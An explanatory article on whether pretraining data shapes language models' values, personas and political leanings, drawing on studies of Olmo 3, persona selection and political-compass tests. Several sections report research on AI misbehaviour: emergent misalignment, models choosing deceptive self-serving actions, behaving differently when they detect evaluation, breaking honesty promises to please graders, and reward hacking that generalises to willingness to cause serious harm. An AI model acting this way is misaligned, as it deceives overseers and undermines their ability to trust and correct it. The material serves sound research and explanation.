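# Whether differences in pretraining data make AI models' values and personas diverge

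## What does it mean for training data to change a model's values?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large body of text, called its corpus. The chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People ask them about spelling and tax forms, but also about immigration, abortion and whether to leave a job, which are questions that no fact settles. A model's answers to these questions can still lean one way, and different models can lean in different directions.

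AI companies train their models on overlapping but not identical text. Much of it comes from the public web, but some companies also pay publishers and websites for text that their rivals lack. If the choice of text shapes how a model answers contested questions, models from different companies could answer them differently simply because of what text each company was able to buy. This is hard to test because companies also vary other things that shape a finished chatbot.

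### From corpus to assistant

Most companies keep the details of training private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, published every stage of its Olmo 3 models, so readers can follow one model from raw text to assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Software removed spam, adult sites and non-English pages, then duplicates, leaving 9.7 billion documents. Classifiers sorted these into 24 topics, including politics, and graded their quality. The developers dropped pages with low grades and repeated the best ones up to seven times. They chose how much of each topic to include by training many small models on different mixes and working out which mix would do best on tests of mathematics, code, science and general knowledge. None of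 the tests measured opinions, so any political or moral slant in the mix is a by-product.

The final mix held 5.93 trillion tokens, the units of text a model reads, each about three quarters of an English word. Web pages made up 76.1% of the mix, academic PDFs 13.6% and code 6.9%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together made up 0.04%.

Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, uses this mix. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and a training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more likely. Midtraining is a shorter, late part of pretraining that uses selected, higher-quality text. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) point out in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that the word has no standard definition, and they use it for an intermediate phase that mixes specialised material with general text. Olmo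 3's midtraining ran to 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining amount, and already included some instructions paired with answers. After further training on long documents, the developers had a base model, a model that has finished pretraining but has not been trained as an assistant.

A base model does little more than continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common on the web, whereas an assistant would answer that the capital is Paris.

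Post-training is the set of stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still trains by predicting the next token, but on example conversations, which teach it to answer. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before it answers, the preferred answers came from a large model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family and the rejected ones from a much smaller Qwen3 model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A simple program can score a mathematics answer, but open-ended conversation has no answer key, so the Olmo developers again used a Qwen3 model as the judge.

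They also used the same base model to make a version that answers directly, without the long reasoning. Several assistants can therefore come from the same pretraining data.

### Values, personas and dispositions

Whether a model has values in the way a person does is an open question, which researchers usually avoid by defining terms such as "value" and "character" through behaviour. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic, defines a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a model's response to a subjective question. The study identifies values from patterns in the responses and makes no claim about what lies inside the model. In its example, a student asks for career advice, and the reply has to give some weight to financial security, personal fulfilment and the family's expectations. If a model's replies put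 security first for many different students and many wordings of the question, then security is one of its values in this sense. Here, a value is a consideration that regularly sways a model's answer when a question has no purely factual answer.

The definition is broad. Huang and colleagues applied it to 308,210 conversations with Anthropic's Claude models and counted 3,307 distinct values, of which the most common were "helpfulness" and "professionalism". A Claude model also did the labelling. Human reviewers agreed with its labels almost every time, but it came from the same company as the models being studied, which is common in this field.

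A persona is a character with stable traits that a model can imitate. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a base model continuing a short story about Linda, who asks a former colleague for a reference, and David, who secretly wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to represent what each of them wants. Under their account, the persona selection model, the assistant that users meet is another such character. They consider it reasonable to attribute beliefs and values to the character, as readers do with a character in a novel, but riskier to attribute them to the model itself. Measuring a model's answers can't show whether the values belong to the character or to the model.

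Training can change a model's persona without changing the values that decide its answers. Lambert reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned one of Meta's Llama models into several personalities and then asked each where to buy steroids. The sarcastic version joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger, the caring one gently suggested healthier approaches, and the poetic one brought up rivers carving stone, but all of them declined to help.

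A disposition is any stable tendency in behaviour, including values, political leanings, cultural defaults and character traits. Models choose their words partly at random, so a single answer is weak evidence of a stable tendency. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) therefore average over many answers. They ask a model 550 questions on 11 topics, collect five answers to each question, and have another model, GPT-4o, estimate the probability that each answer supports, opposes or is neutral on the topic. The tested model's value on a topic is the three average probabilities, for example 0.5 support, 0.4 neutral and 0.1 oppose.

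Their work also shows how a difference in disposition differs from a difference in knowledge. "What is the current immigration rate?" is a factual question, and two models may disagree on it because one of them trained on older text. "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" is another matter. Bhatia and colleagues took a single small Llama base model and fine-tuned one copy on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and another on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers. On immigration, the WildChat copy's probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38. The Alpaca copy's rose by only 0.01, while its probability of an answer supporting immigration went up by 0.15. Both copies had the same pretraining and so nearly the same stock of facts to draw on. What differed was the tendency to take a side. (Here the difference came from fine-tuning; Bhatia and colleagues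 leave the effect of pretraining to other work.)

Differences in values are harder to separate from differences in knowledge when models are pretrained on different text. A corpus full of reports about falling wages teaches different facts about immigration than one full of reports about labour shortages, and those facts may well change a model's answer. One rough check is to put the same facts into the prompt for both models and ask again. If the gap closes, the models differed mostly in knowledge.

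Whether two models appear to have different values also depends on the test. Many researchers use questionnaires made for people. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), for instance, uses the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. But the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that the values models express on questionnaires often differ from those they express in open-ended conversation. Two models may therefore differ on a survey but give similar advice, or the reverse.

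### The corpus effect

The effect of text alone is a counterfactual: how would this model have answered if its developer had trained it on something else? To find out, a researcher would take two corpora, A and B, and pretrain one model on each, keeping the design, the size and the amount of training the same. Both models would then go through identical post-training, P, and take the same test of some value, V. The corpus effect is the difference between the scores:

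corpus effect = V(A, P) − V(B, P)

Midtraining text counts as part of the corpus here. Post-training conversations do not.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on a modest scale in *Alignment Pretraining*. They built several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that differed only in the amount and kind of text about AI in their pretraining data. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text plus about 1% of machine-written documents in which AI systems behave well under pressure. The researchers gave both models identical post-training, then tested them on scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful or deceptive in a way that would serve an AI's own ends. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 34% of the time and the other model 9%,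 a corpus effect of 25 percentage points.

That is a large effect, but the added documents described situations like those in the test, and the texts that companies buy rarely address such situations so directly. The error bars also come from eight variations of the prompt, so they do not measure how much two models trained on the same text might differ by chance.

Why insist on identical post-training? An experiment by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, makes the reason plain. They took survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States give different answers, and scored each model by an agreement score:

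agreement = D / (D + R)

D is the number of questions on which the model gives the Democratic majority's answer, and R is the number on which it gives the Republican majority's answer. A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with each party equally often. The researchers first fine-tuned copies of a model until their scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, then trained these copies further on an evenly balanced set of opinions. Supervised fine-tuning moved the scores to about 0.5, while a common form of preference training left them close to where they had started. This experiment introduced the opinions during post-training, but the result is also relevant to pretraining. The measured effect of a pretraining corpus may be larger or smaller under a different post-training recipe, so reports of that effect should specify the recipe used.

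The definition requires a comparison that released models never provide. Two companies' assistants differ in their pretraining text, but also in size, design, post-training and the hidden instructions that precede each conversation. Each company may also train toward its own model specification, a written account of how its models should behave. Subtracting one score from the other gives V(A, P) − V(B, Q), where Q is the second company's post-training, and this difference does not separate the influence of the text from the influence of everything else. Outsiders cannot easily correct for this. Lambert notes that post-training recipes vary widely and that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details. Companies also often withhold the pretraining text of models that anyone can download, a practice Ettinger and colleagues criticize.

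Olmo 3 allows the opposite comparison. Its versions share a base model and differ in post-training, so the difference between their scores isolates the effect of post-training. The release does not include a model with the same post-training but a different pretraining corpus, and cost is one obvious reason. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a specialised AI chip, or about $40,000 at the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. At the same rate, a single run of the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model cost $2.75 million, and the leading commercial models are even bigger.

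### Three forms of divergence

Even a clean corpus effect is a single number, and different situations can produce the same number. Suppose two models score 0.65 and 0.35 on the party test. The difference is 0.30, and the first model sides more often with Democrats while the second sides more often with Republicans. If the scores were instead 0.90 and 0.60, the difference would still be 0.30, but both models would lean Democratic, one more consistently than the other. People who consulted both models would tend to hear opposing advice in the first case and mostly the same advice in the second, with more exceptions from the model that scored 0.60. Reporting both scores, and whether each is above or below 0.5, distinguishes these cases.

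It is easy to make models differ in how strongly they lean toward an opinion. Liu, Xu and colleagues trained models on sets of opinions with a known imbalance, using five sequences of post-training methods. On questions that the training covered, all five sequences produced models that leaned in the same direction as the training text but more strongly, by an amount that depended on the sequence.

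Divergence can also be confined to certain topics. Tice and colleagues trained one model with extra documents about AI systems behaving badly. Before any post-training, it chose the bad action in 51% of the scenarios those documents covered, compared with 45% for the model trained on ordinary text. On questions with no matching documents, both models did so 40% of the time, so a test of only those questions would have shown no effect of the corpus.

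Averages hide such local differences. If two models differ by 0.33 on one of Bhatia and colleagues' 11 topics and agree on the rest, their overall averages differ by only 0.03, which is easy to dismiss as noise. Gaps in opposite directions on two topics can cancel out. Testing in only one language can also hide differences. Two corpora might contain the same English text but very different Chinese text, and an English-only test could miss a divergence that Chinese-speaking users would encounter.

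## How does text become a disposition?

Pretraining trains a model only to predict the next token, without grading its opinions. The model still picks up opinions because the next word of a document depends on who is writing. A trade union's newsletter might continue "The plan to raise the minimum wage is" with "long overdue", and a small-business magazine with "a blow to". A model that ignored the source would have to split its probability between the two and would predict both poorly. Training therefore teaches the model to use clues about the writer, such as a byline, slang or an opinion three paragraphs earlier, because they reduce its error on later documents with similar clues. After trillions of tokens, the model is good at working out what sort of person is writing and how that person would continue.

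The same is true of people within a text, such as Linda and David in the job reference story. Marks and colleagues extend the point to speeches by Barack Obama and arguments on web forums. Novels also contain invented characters, and science fiction contains robots. A base model therefore has no single outlook, and can write as a union organiser or a café owner depending on the text so far.

### From many characters to one

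The simplest way to get an assistant out of a base model, without further training, is to write a document that looks like the transcript of a conversation and let the model fill in the assistant's lines. In 2021 Askell and colleagues did this by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. The samples are clues to the character whose lines come next. Post-training has the same effect more reliably by changing the model itself, so that the assistant's lines are helpful without any samples.

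According to the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026, this description remains true of the finished product. On this view, pretraining supplies a repertoire of characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits explain most of what users see. Marks and colleagues don't claim the idea is original, and cite versions of it from 2022 onwards. In a stricter version, fine-tuning works like evidence in a calculation of probabilities. Training on a question and a reply makes the sorts of character that would give that reply more probable, and other sorts less so.

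Some odd habits of assistants look like traces of human characters. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Other traces come from fiction about machines. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. The prompt supplied the idea of a secret, but the paperclips are very unlikely to have come from post-training.

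### A toy model

The idea fits on one line:

P(answer) = Σ P(persona) × P(answer | persona)

The probability of an answer is a sum over personas. Each term is the probability that the model adopts a persona times the probability that this persona gives the answer. *R²A* (2026) writes this sum as an integral and calls the two factors persona selection and persona realisation.

Here is a toy model with invented numbers. There are only two personas, a cautious adviser and a bold one. Corpus A gives the cautious persona a probability of 0.6, and corpus B gives it 0.3. A user asks whether to leave a secure job for a start-up. The cautious persona recommends staying with probability 0.8 and the bold one with probability 0.2. Before post-training, then, the two models recommend staying with these probabilities:

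A: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

B: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

The corpus effect on the job question is 18 percentage points before post-training. Both models then go through identical post-training on examples that the cautious persona is 20 times as likely as the bold one to have produced, which multiplies the odds on the cautious persona by 20. In model A, those odds rise from 1.5 (0.6/0.4) to 30, a probability of about 0.97. In model B, they rise from about 0.43 (0.3/0.7) to 8.6, a probability of about 0.90. The gap between the models in the probability of the cautious persona shrinks from 0.30 to 0.07, and the corpus effect shrinks from 18 points to about 4.

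If post-training consisted only of corrections to spreadsheet formulas, both personas would be equally likely to have written the examples, so 0.6 and 0.3 would not change. The toy model therefore predicts that corpus effects should survive mostly where post-training provides little evidence for either persona. Researchers can check this by measuring models between training stages. For example, a company may train heavily on refusing dangerous requests and hardly at all on what grown children owe their parents. Its choice of pretraining text would then matter more on the second subject.

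Even strong evidence does not completely remove the difference. The bold persona still has a probability of 0.10 in model B and 0.03 in model A, so it appears about three times as often in B. This difference hardly matters for career advice but could matter a good deal if the rare persona were dangerous.

The example also leaves out a second way that text affects answers. A corpus teaches what cautious advisers are like as well as how common they are. Suppose cautious advisers recommend staying 80% of the time in corpus A and 60% in corpus B. The two models will then differ by 20 percentage points even if post-training makes both certain to adopt the cautious persona. Similarly, post-training could favour a fair-minded character in a real assistant, while the corpus determines what views on land reform the model associates with fair-minded people. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes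 how a developer could control this by writing the desired persona into the pretraining text and later attaching the assistant to it.

### Narrow training that spreads

If a training example about one subject also carries information about character, post-training provides evidence in more cases than its list of topics suggests. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an assistant on 6,000 examples of code with security holes, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of the assistant's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of its answers to a wider set of 48. When Betley and colleagues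 presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

According to the persona selection model, training on these examples makes malicious characters more probable, because a programmer who secretly adds security holes to someone else's code is more likely than most to be malicious. Those characters also behave badly on other subjects. Writing the same code for a class is not evidence of malice. The effect also occurs with traits other than malice. Training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might have.

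Such explanations are easy to construct after the fact. Most insecure code on the web comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones, and a defender of the theory could have cited this if the model had stayed well behaved. The bird-name result is harder to dismiss, since few living people use those names. Evidence from inside the models is more helpful because it can show whether anything like a character is involved.

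In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Afterwards, 17% to 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The researchers then searched the models' activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) for features, which are recurring patterns tied to recognisable content. Fine-tuning had strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and the "uncensored" characters that some users try to get chatbots to play. Artificially strengthening one such feature in a well-behaved model made 62% of its answers misaligned, though most of the features they tried had no such effect.

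To see what sort of text activates these features, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they did so, using them as a stand-in for the real training data, which is not public. Stories about villains and domination ranked highest. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did. Training on a corpus full of villains may therefore teach a model what villains are like without making its assistant behave like one. Experiments with machine-written examples may also overstate the effect of ordinary prose.

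Nadaf tested two explanations for the spread. One is inference, in which the model treats bad examples as evidence about their author. The other is accumulation, in which the model infers nothing about an author, and the changes that fit the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour as well. Nadaf ran identical replies through an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, twice, describing the speaker first as reckless and then as cautious, and recorded how the model's activations differed. Blocking that difference throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the difference to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%.

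This favours inference, since fine-tuning seems to rely on a distinction between characters that the model already had. The evidence is not conclusive, because blocking the difference also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. The model had also already been post-trained, so the experiment can't show that the distinction came from pretraining. The security-course comparison also did not hold in Nadaf's model, where the course version of the code led to misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the original version.

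The inferred character, if there is one, is not always consistent either. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned copies of a larger Qwen model on six kinds of harmful example. Some of the copies that behaved harmfully also described themselves as harmful, while others still described themselves as aligned. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) attributes to Soligo and colleagues a plainer explanation of why the misbehaviour spreads, which is that general misbehaviour is easier for the training algorithm to find than misbehaviour confined to one topic. That may well be true, but a ready-made bad character would be one reason it is easier.

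### Statements and reactions

All these models learned from examples of how to reply. A corpus also contains many statements about people and things, which can change a model's behaviour without examples of that behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When later told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although no training example had shown Pangolin doing so. In a similar experiment, Hua and colleagues trained a model on documents stating that it adds certain annotations to its code only during evaluations. The model then added them when it was told, or could work out, that it was being evaluated.

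This is unsurprising on the persona account, because descriptions of a character are evidence about it, just as its own lines are. A model that has learned facts about Pangolin uses them when it writes Pangolin's part. Descriptions of AI systems in a corpus could shape an assistant in the same way, and Tice and colleagues used stories about AI for this purpose.

People also reveal beliefs indirectly, through their reactions to small events. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether a model trained on such reactions picks up the underlying beliefs. They drew on a theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy that a core belief about oneself, such as being incapable or unlovable, shapes what a person notices, how they explain events and whether they try. For each of six beliefs, three negative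 and three positive, GPT-4o wrote about 340 brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Almost none named the belief. The researchers then fine-tuned ten open models on these reactions, using a separate copy of each model for each belief.

They then gave the copies a questionnaire written by clinicians, with six replies to each question, one for each belief. They analyzed answers to kinds of questions that the training had left out, about general rules for living, coping, memory and the causes of events. Before training, the models chose any given belief 16.7% of the time on average, which is chance. Afterwards, they chose the trained belief on 31% to 41% of the questions. Copies trained on neutral reactions did not show this pattern.

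Behaviour outside the questionnaire changed as well. On factual questions that both versions could answer correctly, copies trained on the belief of being incapable chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as copies trained on the opposite belief. Wu and colleagues had predicted the direction of this effect before testing, which makes it better evidence than if they had explained it afterwards. They had also predicted that the belief of being unlovable would affect behaviour, but it had no clear effect. The copies showed no emergent misalignment, giving misaligned answers to at most 0.1% of the usual test questions, so a test for bad behaviour can evidently miss a shift in character.

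Most pretraining text reports what other people think. Wu and colleagues tested something similar by rewriting the reactions as the thoughts of a man called Sam and training three of the models on them. The shift was 15 to 17 points, nearly as large as the 19 to 22 points when the models learned the reactions as their own replies. But every sentence in each set came from a single belief, and replacing some of them with reactions from another belief weakened the effect. A real corpus mixes beliefs in this way on an enormous scale. A newspaper archive with one consistent outlook might have some of this effect on subjects that little other text covers, but probably much less on subjects that are widely debated online.

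### How early the characters form

If post-training selects from an existing repertoire, base models should contain traces of that repertoire, and several studies have found some. Marks and colleagues describe work by Lu and colleagues on a direction in a model's activations that separates its assistant persona from other characters. The same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can detect emotional content from a base model's activations as accurately as from the finished assistant's.

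In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (May 2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues looked earlier in training. They tested 17 snapshots of the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute had published from throughout its pretraining. They looked for four traits: evil, sycophancy (agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right), impoliteness and humour. A base model does not follow instructions, so they described a character, for instance an Alex who wants to cause harm, and let the model continue a story about Alex finding a neighbour's wallet. To calculate a persona vector for a trait, they averaged the model's activations over continuations that showed the trait and subtracted the average over continuations that showed its opposite. Adding this vector to the model's activations should make the trait more pronounced.

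Usable vectors for the traits appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. The method only works on a model that can already write coherent text, so the traits may have formed earlier. They developed at different rates. Evil, which is common online and simple to portray, was near full strength by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end. The vectors also kept changing, and the earliest scored only about 0.3 against their final versions, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Even so, vectors from early snapshots worked when the researchers added them to the finished assistant, so post-training had not replaced the underlying representations.

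The results were similar for Apertus, a multilingual model with a different mix of text. All four traits were present at the earliest available snapshot, 1.4% of the way through pretraining. But the vectors for evil taken from most of Apertus's pretraining had almost no effect on its finished assistant.

Two models trained on different corpora had thus formed the same familiar characters early on. Any large collection of web text probably supplies these characters, so adding a publisher's archive would be more likely to change how likely a model is to adopt them than to create them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did not measure that likelihood, however, or vary the corpus while keeping everything else fixed. A model can represent a trait that it almost never shows. For example, without an added vector, answers in their main comparison scored less than 2 out of 100 for evil.

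### What personas may not explain

Marks and colleagues are confident that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave, but unsure whether personas fully explain that behavior. Their main reason for thinking they might is that post-training mostly rewards replies that a knowledgeable, decent person could have written, and a model that can already write as such a person needs to learn little else.

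One of their own experiments suggests that post-training changes more than how the model writes the Assistant's lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide whether the Assistant got a dice problem, which it prefers, or a request to plan a mass poisoning, which it avoids. Although the model was writing the user's words, it chose the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The base model typically gave the two results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences may affect everything the model writes, or post-training may have given the model preferences that belong to no character.

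Marks and colleagues also describe how an aim could arise without a persona. If a developer rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, the model might learn to switch to whichever character holds the user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement, though none of its characters had that aim. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without imitation, since programs have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without any human games. Marks and colleagues expect longer post-training to make this more likely, although they did not notice their persona-based account becoming less useful in 2025, when post-training grew considerably.

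The rival view is that long reinforcement learning builds tendencies that no character in the corpus explains, the clearest candidate being a tendency to do whatever scores well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a long run of reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each snapshot on invented documents about what the grader, the program that scores the model's work, rewards. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late snapshot broke it 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded completed tasks, and 9% of the time if they said that it rewarded honesty. An early snapshot broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Both snapshots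 had the same pretraining, so the increased sensitivity to the grader came from reinforcement learning.

A second experiment is harder for the simple persona account to explain. Anthropic had earlier found that training a Claude model to cheat on coding tasks made it broadly misaligned, as the account predicts, because cheating suggests a bad character. *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, August 2026) describes a large Claude model trained by reinforcement learning on 80 sets of tasks that it could cheat on. The model became willing to do serious harm for a high score, but it appeared aligned where there was no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving. The bad behaviour had spread to other graded tasks but not to the model's character in general.

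In *RL Creates Split Personas* (2026), Jan Betley, first author of the original study of emergent misalignment, suggests an amendment: with enough reinforcement learning, a model learns to adopt whichever persona is most likely to earn a reward in each context. He offers no new experiments, but the idea fits the toy model if the evidence favors the cautious persona 20 to 1 in ordinary conversation and the bold persona 20 to 1 in graded tasks. Models A and B would then both be cautious in conversation and bold when graded, and their corpora would matter most in situations unlike either.

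The amendment may use the word "persona" too broadly. In a reply to Betley's post, a researcher on the o3 experiment doubted that any type of person optimises for the approval of a company's leadership, and was unsure what the persona selection model would have predicted about graders. If no persona is involved, the formula doesn't cover this tendency, and two companies' models could differ in it because of their training tasks even if their corpora were identical.

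## Do political leanings follow the training data?

If models learn opinions from the writers they imitate, text from one political camp should push a model towards that camp. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) tested this on two small models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The researchers continued each model's pretraining on one of six corpora of similar size: left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning news, or Reddit posts from left-leaning, right-leaning or non-political forums. They filtered out hateful text to avoid creating hateful models.

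They measured the result with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". It gives an economic score from left to right and a social score from libertarian to authoritarian, each between −10 and 10. RoBERTa fills in missing words, so the researchers gave it the sentence "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "disagree". GPT-2 wrote a reply to each statement, and another program judged whether the reply agreed.

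Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. RoBERTa moved the most when it trained on left-leaning Reddit posts, which took its social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were far smaller. On average, the Reddit corpora changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.90, while the news corpora changed them by 0.64 and 0.61. More text and more passes over it did not push the model to the extremes. In one exception to the general pattern, right-leaning Reddit posts from after Donald Trump took office in January 2017 left RoBERTa further left on economics than earlier posts from the same forums did. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model had picked up anti-establishment feeling on the right, but the result could also be noise.

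The partisan training affected misinformation detection as well as answers to the questionnaire. When the researchers trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect misinformation, the left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning media and missed more misinformation from outlets such as CNN and the New York Times. The right-leaning versions did the opposite.

### What a questionnaire measures

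A shift of 0.64 points on a 20-point scale is meaningful only if the test gives stable results. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave the same 62 statements to ten assistants, including versions of GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. The test has no neutral option. When they weren't pressed, four models never picked a permitted answer, and the most compliant model picked one 75.8% of the time. In a sample of the replies that didn't give a permitted answer, 95% included a statement that the model could not hold opinions, and 63% argued both sides.

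Most earlier studies had forced models to choose an answer. Röttger and colleagues also tried this, with prompts as strong as "or I will lose my job". Some models then complied, while the Llama 2 models stopped answering. A choice made under such pressure is weak evidence of how a model responds when a user asks about taxes.

Small changes in wording also shifted the models' scores. Asking Mistral how it "perceives" a statement, instead of asking for its "perspective", moved its economic score from −3.6 to −6.0. A similar change moved GPT-3.5's social score by 2.5 points. Both shifts were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart. When the models wrote something longer, such as a blog post, GPT-3.5's majority answer switched from agreement to disagreement on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral's on 23. Neither model's majority answer switched the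 other way, so the questionnaire format probably produced some of the agreement. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that in seven newer open models, swapping one side's preferred term for the other's reversed the model's position in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs, but in only 9.8% of free-response pairs.

Most of the shifts in the 2023 experiment are therefore no larger than those that rewording alone produced in other models. GPT-2 was also the least stable of the models that Feng and colleagues tested for sensitivity to wording. RoBERTa's six-point shift after training on left-leaning Reddit posts is much harder to attribute to the questionnaire's wording.

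Base models are even harder to test this way, because repeated questions can bring up different characters. If half of them agree with a statement and half disagree, the average is zero, the same as a consistent moderate's score. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that models that respond to a question's format and ignore its content score near the centre of the compass. A near-central score may therefore mean only that the model has few consistent views to measure. Post-training can then seem to create a political lean when it has mostly made the answers more consistent.

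The direction of a political lean is more dependable than its size. Röttger and colleagues tested two models with ten different wordings, and both stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart with all ten. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by David Rozado, who found that models lean the same way on a range of questionnaires.

### The politics of open corpora

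Developers usually train models on broad collections of web text, whose politics nobody chose, rather than on left-leaning Reddit posts alone. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) examines several collections that are open to inspection. These include the pretraining, midtraining and post-training data of Olmo 3 and its predecessor Olmo 2, as well as RefinedWeb and the Pile, the pretraining corpora of two other open models, Falcon 2 and Pythia.

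The corpora are too large to read in full, so the researchers drew random samples, including 200,000 documents each from RefinedWeb and the Pile. Language models sorted the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. Most neutral documents covered nonpolitical subjects such as cancer research, chemistry and sport. As a check, the researchers sampled Olmo 2's pretraining corpus twice. The smaller sample was 4.1% left-leaning and 1.5% right-leaning, and one twice as large was 4.3% left-leaning and 1.6% right-leaning.

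The pretraining and midtraining corpora contained between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The Pile had the highest ratio of these corpora, with 3.9% of its documents left-leaning and 1.5% right-leaning. The post-training sets were more skewed, with between 4.5 and 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

The reliability of these ratios depends on the classifiers. Ceron and colleagues tested theirs on articles from 94 popular American news sites, which experts had rated for political leaning. The revised study combines two models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. On its own, Gemma 4 was right about 87% of the time when it labelled an article left- or right-leaning, but it found only 50% of the left-leaning articles and 68% of the right-leaning ones. Missing more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones would make a corpus look less left-leaning than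 it is.

An earlier version of the study used a different classifier, Llama 3.1, which had the opposite problem. It wrongly labelled 14.1% of neutral articles as left-leaning and 5.5% as right-leaning, a ratio of 2.6 to one. The imbalance in the Pile is almost exactly the same, so neutral pages mistaken for political ones could explain part of it. The counts for the Pile and RefinedWeb are identical in the two versions, although the classifier changed. Some of the spread from 1.66 to 2.55 may therefore come from the classifiers.

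A second check uses the experts' ratings of news sites instead of classifying documents. Among sampled pages from sites rated as leaning left or right, 80% to 86% came from left-leaning sites. But about 74% of the rated sites lean left, which partly explains the high share. When the earlier version corrected for this, the left-leaning share fell to between 59% and 65%. A left-leaning majority is fairly well supported, though its exact size remains uncertain.

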